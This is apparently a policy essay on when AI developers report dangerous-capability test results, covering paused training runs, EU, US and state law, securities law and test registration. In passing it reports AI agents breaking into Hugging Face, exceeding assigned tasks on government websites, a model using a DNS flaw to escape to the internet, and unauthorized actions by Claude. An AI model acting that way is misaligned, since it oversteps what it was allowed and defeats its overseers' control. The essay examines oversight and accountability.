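In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued against timing safety tests around a model's release. A powerful AI model can cause harm before it has any customers, because thieves can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, or the model can act against the company's intentions while doing internal work. Testing before sale makes sense for most other products because the main danger is to the customer. METR wanted AI companies to test models earlier and be more open about what their internal models could do.

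This argument became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious incidents, including this one. A safety report published at release would have come only after the break-in.

Developers still have reasons to wait. A model changes throughout training, so a report on a June snapshot may be wrong by October. The safeguards that matter most to customers may not exist until shortly before launch. Early reports can also help competitors, as Charnock and colleagues recognised.

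Reports written before anyone uses a model can also miss important dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, employees saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

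This case supports publishing a second report after some weeks of internal use, but not waiting for a release, since OpenAI learned about the failures without one and published its account while access was still limited. The other reasons for delay also weaken once a company shelves a model, because the model has stopped changing, there is no launch to protect, and competitors may learn only that an approach had disappointing or dangerous results. The company may still need to keep its training method secret, but it can describe a test result without revealing the method.

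A practical rule would require a company to report on a model when staff first use it for real work, and again when the company releases or abandons it. A model that crossed a capability threshold would need a report even if neither had happened. Requiring a report on every snapshot would be excessive, because a large company may produce hundreds that nobody uses. For Heron, the rule would mean a report in July, when the testers found that it could help a novice, an update in August, when employees started to use it, and a short notice in October.

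### What the written promises are worth

Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted parts: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company. A policy got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

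The overall scores were low. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have reached 54%, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

The companies did better on openness about evaluation results:

| Company | Score for openness about evaluation results |
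|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% |
| OpenAI | 64% |
| Microsoft | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% |

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies on promises to report because it promised results or summaries to several audiences, including the public, government bodies, its staff and its board. At least one company scored zero. All twelve scored zero on one component of the measure, a promise to let outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression.

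These percentages don't measure how many of a company's results become public. A policy can score well by naming many audiences in firm language, even if its promise to the public starts only at release. Google DeepMind scored 43% without promising the public anything, because information for governments also earned credit. For someone trying to find out about a shelved model, the event that triggers disclosure matters more than the score.

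The scores are also becoming dated. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 77% does not apply to the Risk Reports in version 3. The scoring involves judgment, and SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write the policy that came third overall. The team published its reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them.

A good written policy may also have little effect. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its policy to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the policy contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft, but someone who had only the final version would not have known this.

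### Reports on paused training

In the second half of 2026, companies began to publish more about training, mostly because their models had caused trouble. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards and did smaller-scale training. Two weeks later, in a post about Astra, OpenAI gave 28 August as the restart date but did not disclose what the run would produce.

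Anthropic followed with an announcement at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents that it disclosed in July. It had also briefly stopped its own tests and paused for several weeks some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

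Axios did not name the models whose training had paused, so nobody can later ask Anthropic how the interruption affected a particular model or whether that model's results changed after the new safeguards. Anthropic said it would work with METR on an independent review. This commits Anthropic to further scrutiny of the incidents, which is useful, but not to reporting on the models.

OpenAI's next pause shows how hard it can be to reconstruct events from announcements. In late September, the company said it had stopped training its latest models. The Romanian news report *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, from Adevărul, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had added further safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again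 in future. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the second pause in three months.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, gives a different immediate cause. It reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, so the pause would have ended on 1 October.

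The public seems to have learned of the restart only on 24 October, when The Jakarta Post ran the Reuters story *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Either OpenAI had already been training again for about three weeks, or the 11 days covered only part of the pause and some work restarted later. Anyone who relied on the September announcement could have believed for most of October that the most capable models were still on hold.

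The November post is nevertheless a good outcome report on the pause, because it gives the cause and length and describes the company's safeguards. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems to keep frontier training environments off the live internet, according to IT之家. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the post also mentions the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But none of this tells readers what the research model could do, apart from getting past one network barrier.

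During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a rule that would address part of the release problem. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, detailed arguments from evidence about a system's risks, like those that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework for putting it into practice.

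A safety case would exist before release, so a company that shelved Heron would already have one. But the proposal mainly covers what a developer must know before it continues, and a company could meet it with a document that no outsider ever saw. If OpenAI also promised to publish a summary of each safety case, with a date for an update when the run ended, it would fix most of the problem for its own models.

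The clearest promises of later reports concern outside reviews. Anthropic has planned one with METR, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assessments inside OpenAI that will lead to reports, including one focused on its largest reinforcement learning run. In its September statement, OpenAI gave a condition for restarting but no date for a report, and in its safety case proposal it promised a framework rather than results. A search found no promise from either company to publish what a paused run eventually produced.

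Anthropic's latest delay is easier to check. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Smaller research runs would continue. Outsiders can ask in January whether the run has started, but they will have to rely on Anthropic's answer.

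Amodei also proposed requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, and to report serious incidents publicly. These requirements would apply to Heron even if it never went on sale. Outsiders would learn nothing from a risk assessment unless the company published a version of it. Amodei doubted that voluntary measures would be enough and wanted Congress to put the requirements into law.

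## What the law requires developers to report

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring developers to report AI training runs or evaluations. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead in December without comprehensive federal legislation. What a developer must report about an unreleased model therefore depends mostly on state law, European law and, for companies that sell shares, securities law.

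Some of these rules apply well before release, but the earlier a rule applies, the less the public usually sees of the resulting report. Notices about planned runs go to officials, who keep most of what they receive confidential.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What the public sees | Planned run covered? | Unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never in force) | A very large run planned within six months | Commerce Department | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
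| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model that meets or will meet a computing threshold | European Commission | A list of models, without trade secrets | Yes | Disputed if the developer plans no release |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | A summary, if needed to deal with the risk | No | Disputed |
| California SB 53, release report | Making a model available to others | The public | The report, with redactions | No | No |
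| California SB 53, internal-use summary | A schedule, by default every three months | State emergency office | Nothing | No | Yes |
| US order of June 2026 | The developer's choice | Federal agencies | Nothing | By choice | By choice |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None stated | A committee of the company's board | Nothing required | No | Yes, from training onwards |

### The American rule that covered planned runs

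President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to solving the problem of missing results. It applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, large general-purpose models with possible military or other dangerous uses. These companies had to report continuously to the government, whether or not they released a model. The reports had to cover current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

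The order initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ after about 29 days, so a two-month run would easily exceed the threshold.

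In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system. Every quarter, a company would have had to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to declare would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

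Heron's makers settled their plans in January, so the bureau would have heard of the run by mid-April at the latest. In July it could have asked about the finding that Heron could help a novice make a biological weapon. After the company shelved the model in October, the quarterly returns would have given officials regular chances to ask what had happened to it.

The bureau's proposal would have given this information to the government but not to the public, including journalists, researchers and customers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence and generally keeps that information confidential. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to deal with industrial supply, not to supervise software.

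President Trump scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). The bureau did not finish the rule, so it never took effect.

### Europe's notice before or during training

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets a similar but lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Heron's chips would reach that figure in about three days.

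Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The second date matters more because companies reserve chips months in advance and so, according to the act's preamble, can know before training ends that a model will qualify. A company with firm plans for a run of Heron's size would often know before training begins.

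The notice contains little about what the model can do. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk. On the ladder of statements, the notice is a "run planned" or "run begun" statement made to a regulator. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it can leave out trade secrets. Article 52 does not separately require a company to report that it has abandoned a run, so a regulator might have to ask.

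Other articles require developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. A signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a Model Report by the time it places a model on the European market. The report covers how the company tested the model, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version on time.

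A regulator would usually learn far more from a Model Report than the public learns from a system card. But signatories to the Code have to publish a summary only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. The public may therefore get only an outline of the capabilities disclosed to officials.

### Whether European duties reach internal models

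If Heron's developer decides not to release the model but its engineers keep using it, the company may have no further duties under the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them "on the market", which means supplying them for distribution or use in the course of business. A company that gives a model only to its own staff has arguably not supplied it to anyone. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

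The preamble partly supports this narrow reading. It exempts a company's own model when the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and when the use does not affect people's rights. Both conditions are open to dispute. Suppose Heron writes most of the code for the chatbot the company sells, or produces training data for the company's next public model. The company could say that human programmers might have done the same work, while a regulator could reply that the product would not exist in its present form without Heron.

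The timing of the notice also supports a wider reading. Article 52 applies when a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen long before a sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines likewise apply the duties for models with systemic risk to a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. But a duty can begin before release and still apply only to models that the company intends to release. The timing argument is therefore much weaker if Heron's makers always planned to keep it internal than if they shelved it after giving notice.

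It can also be unclear whether EU law covers a model used only outside the EU. If only staff in San Francisco use a model, its only connection with the European market may be through the products it helps to build. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies unclear scope as one of the main ways internal models can escape oversight. Until the Commission takes a clear position in a real case or the EU's Court of Justice rules, a company that uses its strongest model only internally and outside the EU has a reasonable argument for not reporting it, but relying on that argument carries some legal risk.

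### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, distinguishes between releasing a model and using it internally. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. In it, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon, so Heron's July finding would clearly be relevant.

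Release means making the model available to a third party for use, so a launch restricted to fifty business customers would probably count. Giving an outsider access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count. Heron never reaches a customer, so its makers would not have to publish a transparency report, which is the same gap the companies' own promises leave.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they give the office a different reasonable schedule. The duty applies even if the company never sells the model, and it is the closest current American law comes to requiring regular outcome reports on unreleased models.

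The summary could still leave out the July finding. A trial of how much Heron helps novices measures what might happen if the public got access to it, while an assessment of internal use might deal mainly with whether Heron could evade its supervisors or sabotage research. If the company concluded that its security and staff vetting made misuse of Heron's biological knowledge very unlikely, it could summarise the assessment in a sentence or two without giving a score. The public would not see even this short summary, because the law exempts these summaries from California's public records act.

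SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A bad test score alone is not an incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore not have to report many alarming discoveries made during testing.

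The law's ban on false statements may be more useful to readers of announcements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If Heron's makers announced that biological testing had "raised no significant concerns", they would risk breaking this rule even though they had no duty to publish the test. They would have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Saying nothing would not break the rule. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for the companies concerned.

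New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to an emergency but will do little for someone waiting for the result of an announced test, since a test can finish without an incident to report.

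### Federal tests that nobody has to mention

The federal government returned to testing models in 2026, this time by inviting developers to take part. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyberattack abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

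Developers can ask for a decision on whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to Geo News, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies pushed for 14. The order rules out using this scheme as the basis for mandatory licensing or approval.

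The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports often describe. That gives the government an earlier look at a model with a staged launch. A model that will never leave the company has no planned release to count from. Heron's July finding also would not make it a covered model, because the threshold concerns cyberattacks, not biology.

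The agencies finished the testing framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others that week to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), which also covers complaints from smaller laboratories.

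CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say whether a company had taken part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given model passed, failed or never entered the process. In the disclosure models, this keeps *q*, the probability that a result exists, well below 1 for most AI models. Sam Altman raised *q* for Astra by saying that OpenAI had submitted it for review and that the process had been "productive". His comment gave no verdict, so it belongs at best in the "test done" row of the ladder.

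There are good reasons to classify some of this work, since published details could help attackers and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them. These reasons apply only weakly to the fact that a test took place. The government could publish a list of the models it had examined, with dates, and keep the scores secret. Some companies might then stop volunteering, for fear that customers would ask why a model was on the list, or why it had disappeared before launch. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House only for the framework, and publishing the framework's general standards would not reveal any company's result.

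### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has four layers of control, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

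The first layer begins during training and explicitly includes biosecurity, so it would cover Heron's July result. The finding could pass through all four layers without the company disclosing any of it beyond what the auditor saw. According to the Accord, the layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence, but none of them requires a public report. The Accord is weaker in this respect than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety reports for significant new releases.

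A former member of the government committee that reviews foreign investments argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers would strike the words "believe" and "should" from a binding agreement because nobody can prove a breach. That criticism is fair for the pact's main clause, in which the signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The pact ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", but this is still not enforceable and has no date.

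Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, sees one advance on the 2023 pledges, a commitment to place outside experts inside the development process with the power to raise the alarm. These experts could know that a company had run a test and shelved the model. Whether the public found out would depend on their contracts, and the quoted text of the Accord does not include a right to publish.

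The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the statement, which also says the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The companies agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place by the end of December. Outsiders will be able to check whether that announcement appears, but they still don't know when to expect a test result.

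The administration set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the group will produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February. The report could describe the testing scheme in general terms, but the announcement doesn't commit the group to naming models.

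### Bills that could strengthen or remove these duties

Federal law may soon strengthen or weaken reporting requirements. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Depending on how courts read "new", that could have limited the state laws that now require reports on internal use. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

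*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models from being released. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Officials who could block a release would have a strong reason to demand test results beforehand. But that power might not help with Heron, since a company that shelves a model has no release to block. If the override removed California's internal-use summaries, officials could know less about such models than they do now.

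Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding risk rules, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California's duties remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

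### What a listed company may leave out

Securities law gives some companies an extra reason to be careful about what they announce. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at a company value of $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June, and Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company have been public for years.

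American law requires a listed company to file regular reports on set topics and announce certain events. Otherwise, the company can usually keep quiet, even about things that might interest investors. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), bans false statements of important facts. It also bans leaving out an important fact if the omission makes what the company has said misleading.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided how far this covers silence. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage terminals, many of which held a heavy fuel oil. An international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for that oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the threat in its filings. Its share price fell by about 41% after it announced that customers had booked less storage. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that financial reporting rules required the company to disclose the threat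 earlier.

The Court held unanimously that a *pure omission* does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the disclosure. An omission violates the rule only if it makes a statement misleading, which lawyers call a *half-truth*. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

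If Heron's developer is a listed company and says nothing about biological testing, then under *Macquarie* investors cannot sue it under Rule 10b-5(b) simply for withholding the July result. If the company announces the testing, investors may have a claim, because omitting the result might make the announcement misleading. The strength of that claim depends on what the company said and when it said it.

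A statement in the spring that the company "will test Heron for biological risk before release" describes a plan, and US law gives listed companies a *safe harbour* for such forward-looking statements. In private lawsuits, it protects the company if the statement was labelled as forward-looking and came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. If the company honestly meant to run the test, a bad result in July would not make the spring statement a lie. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a company must ever update a statement that was true when made.

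Now suppose the company announces in August that "biological testing supports our plan to release Heron this autumn". This statement describes existing evidence as well as a plan, and the company holds a test result that points the other way. The federal appeals court that covers California considered a similar case in *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016). Arena had cited animal studies in support of its weight-loss drug without revealing that regulators were worried about cancer in a rat study. Arena had scientific arguments that the tumours did not matter for people, but the court let the investors' case continue because Arena could not rely on the animal studies and leave out the worrying one. By the same reasoning, the August announcement would probably be a half-truth.

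The hardest case is a true but bare statement in August that "outside experts have finished testing Heron for biological risk". The company could say that it reported only the end of testing, and that no reasonable investor would take this to mean Heron had passed. An investor could reply that companies usually announce finished tests to reassure people, particularly if the sentence appeared in a post about the coming launch. Jin and colleagues' experiment on silence gives the investor some support, because many receivers in their game were too trusting about what senders withheld. But a court would ask how a reasonable investor would read the announcement, not how participants in a laboratory game behaved.

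No court appears to have decided a case about an announced dangerous capability evaluation with an adverse, unpublished result, and *Macquarie* does not settle how such a case should be decided. The Supreme Court expressly left open when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, what counts as a "statement made", and whether two other parts of Rule 10b-5, which concern fraudulent schemes and practices, can cover a pure omission.

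### Prospectuses and risk warnings

Stricter rules apply to the registration statement a company files to first sell its shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the final version of such a statement leaves out an important fact that the rules required the company to include. The Court in *Macquarie* contrasted Section 11 with Rule 10b-5(b). Investors suing under Section 11 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings.

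Securities rules require a company to discuss the main risks of an investment and known trends that are likely to affect its finances, but not to list every alarming test in its prospectus. A company might have to disclose a result that forced it to abandon its next flagship model, but probably not a bad score on an experimental snapshot.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 pages of a 335-page document for investors to risks, including that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Warnings like this help protect a company from the complaint that it hid a danger, but they can mislead if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a California-based appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders *could*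 misuse users' data, because the company allegedly knew that this had already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard the case, but dismissed it in 2024 without ruling.

If Heron's developer shelved the model because it was too dangerous to release, then warned in a prospectus that "future models may prove too dangerous to release", investors would have a serious argument under the Facebook decision that the word "may" misled them. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this.

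*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, notes that Anthropic commits to embedding outside evaluators in the company but makes other measures to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry. If Anthropic later dropped the evaluators but still described them to shareholders as a safeguard, it would face a legal risk that an unlisted company making the same claim in a blog post might not.

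### Whom securities law protects

Investors have to show that the missing fact was *material*, which means a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how large its effect would be. Suppose the July result creates a 10% chance of a delay that would cut a $1.5 trillion company's value by $150 billion. The expected loss is $15 billion, a large sum but only 1% of the company's value. Courts apply no fixed percentage, so lawyers could argue either way. The same result at a small start-up with one product would almost certainly be material.

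Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly and that the deception caused them a loss. People the model might harm have no claim under these rules unless they also bought shares. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk fits their interests better and also covers unlisted companies, but they can't sue under it themselves.

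The law on half-truths also makes silence safer than a partial announcement. A cautious lawyer might tell Heron's makers not to mention the test, which would protect the company but make it harder for outsiders to notice that a result was missing. With little extra legal risk, the company can instead announce that testing has finished, state that it has not published the findings and that nobody should assume they were favourable, and specify when it will say more.

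## Registering tests in advance and checking the register

*Registration* is meant to stop companies from keeping quiet about tests that go badly. Before a company runs a test, it records in a register kept by someone else what it will do, how it will judge the outcome and when it will report. Because it doesn't yet know the result, it can't register only the tests that go well. Medicine has worked this way for more than twenty years, with mixed success.

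### The file drawer in medicine

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the *file drawer problem* in 1979. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, while studies that find nothing stay in researchers' drawers. Suppose a hundred teams test a useless drug, and each claims success if chance alone had less than a 5% probability of producing a benefit at least as large as the one it observed. About five teams will claim success, and if only those five publish, every published trial will favour the drug.

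Outsiders normally cannot see which studies went unpublished. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, looked for them by searching for journal articles that matched the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of trials for 12 antidepressants. Drug companies must tell the FDA about the trials they intend to use in an application for approval, including how they will analyse the data. The FDA therefore had a list of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, and its own verdict on each one.

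| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals published 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. Of the trials on the FDA's list, only 51% were positive. The drugs beat placebo in the FDA's data too, but the published articles made them look about a third more effective.

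The 22 unpublished trials are an ordinary example of the file-drawer problem. The 11 in the next column are more worrying for anyone designing a register, because a reader who checked only whether an article had appeared would have counted them as reported. Their methods appeared to differ from those the companies had given the FDA beforehand, and only someone with the original plan could have noticed.

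The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and it now has over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would publish only trials that had been registered at the start. A 2007 law required registration for most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, apart from the earliest safety studies. Sponsors must also post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, although they can get more time in some circumstances. Since 2017 this requirement has also covered products that the FDA has never approved, which are comparable to AI models that developers shelve.

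Reporting did improve. When Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with four newer antidepressants, they found that companies had accurately published 7 of 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but a fall from 57% to 8% is hard to explain if the earlier researchers had all reported the outcome they first planned to measure.

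The deadlines worked much less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and late for 964. They had posted none for the remaining 1,523, more than a third of the total.

DeVito and colleagues blamed a lack of enforcement. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021. Sponsors therefore paid no fine for missing the deadline, but needed staff time to meet it. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did better than sponsors with few, probably because they had people whose job was to file the results. Leading AI developers are rich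 and few, so they would have less excuse than a small hospital. DeVito's group at Oxford also runs a website that names every sponsor with an overdue trial. This puts pressure on sponsors at little cost, and an AI register could do the same from its first day.

### An entry for Heron

AI research has little experience with registering tests in advance or checking a register. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals do not require researchers to register experiments, although one large conference held workshops on the idea in 2020 and 2021. The table, in which everything is invented, shows what an entry might look like for a biology test of Heron.

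| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | BIO-014, registered 4 May |
| Model | The Heron snapshot that the company selects for internal use |
| Question | Does Heron help novices plan harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills as making a dangerous virus? |
| Participants | 200 adults without laboratory training, divided at random: 100 with Heron and the internet, 100 with the internet only |
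| Elicitation | Refusals removed, web search on, two hours' practice in prompting |
| Main measure | Share of participants with a workable written plan, as judged by three virologists who don't know who had Heron |
| Decision rule | The company will treat its threshold as reached unless the 95% confidence interval for Heron's advantage lies wholly below 20 percentage points |
| Earlier work | Two pilots of eight people each; 15 versions of the instructions; best pilot result attached |
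| Who sees it | A government testing institute sees everything now. The public sees the number, subject and due date now and the rest at closing |
| Due | 31 July, or the day staff start to use Heron if that is earlier |
| Closed | 29 July: details withheld, full report lodged with the institute. Public verdict: threshold reached |

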